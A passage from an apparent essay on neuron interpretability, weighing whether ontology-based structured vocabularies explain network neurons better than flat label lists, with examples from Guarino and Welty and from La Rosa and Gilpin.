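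A second reply is that ontology engineering can add categories missing from the original list. When Guarino and Welty analysed "caterpillar" and "butterfly", they found that the taxonomy lacked a category for the animal that passes through both stages, so they added "lepidopteran". Biologists already had that word, but the taxonomy would have needed the category even if they hadn't. A researcher could likewise give a provisional name to the pictures that activate a neuron, then record which known labels contain the new category, overlap with it or exclude it. These relations would help to locate an unfamiliar concept without treating it as a familiar one.

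Neither reply establishes that a structured vocabulary fits neurons better than a flat one. La Rosa and Gilpin explained one neuron of the bird network three times, first with only species, colours and shapes, then with only body parts, and finally with all the levels together. The combined vocabulary had the highest IoU, which is expected because it allows every rule that the smaller ones allow. The separate searches still showed which kinds of bird and which body parts the neuron responds to. A fair comparison of flat and structured vocabularies would explain the same neurons with both, keep the number of possible rules similar, and then check which rules better predict the neurons' activations on new pictures. Those pictures would have to include combinations that the original dataset lacked, such as wheels without cars.
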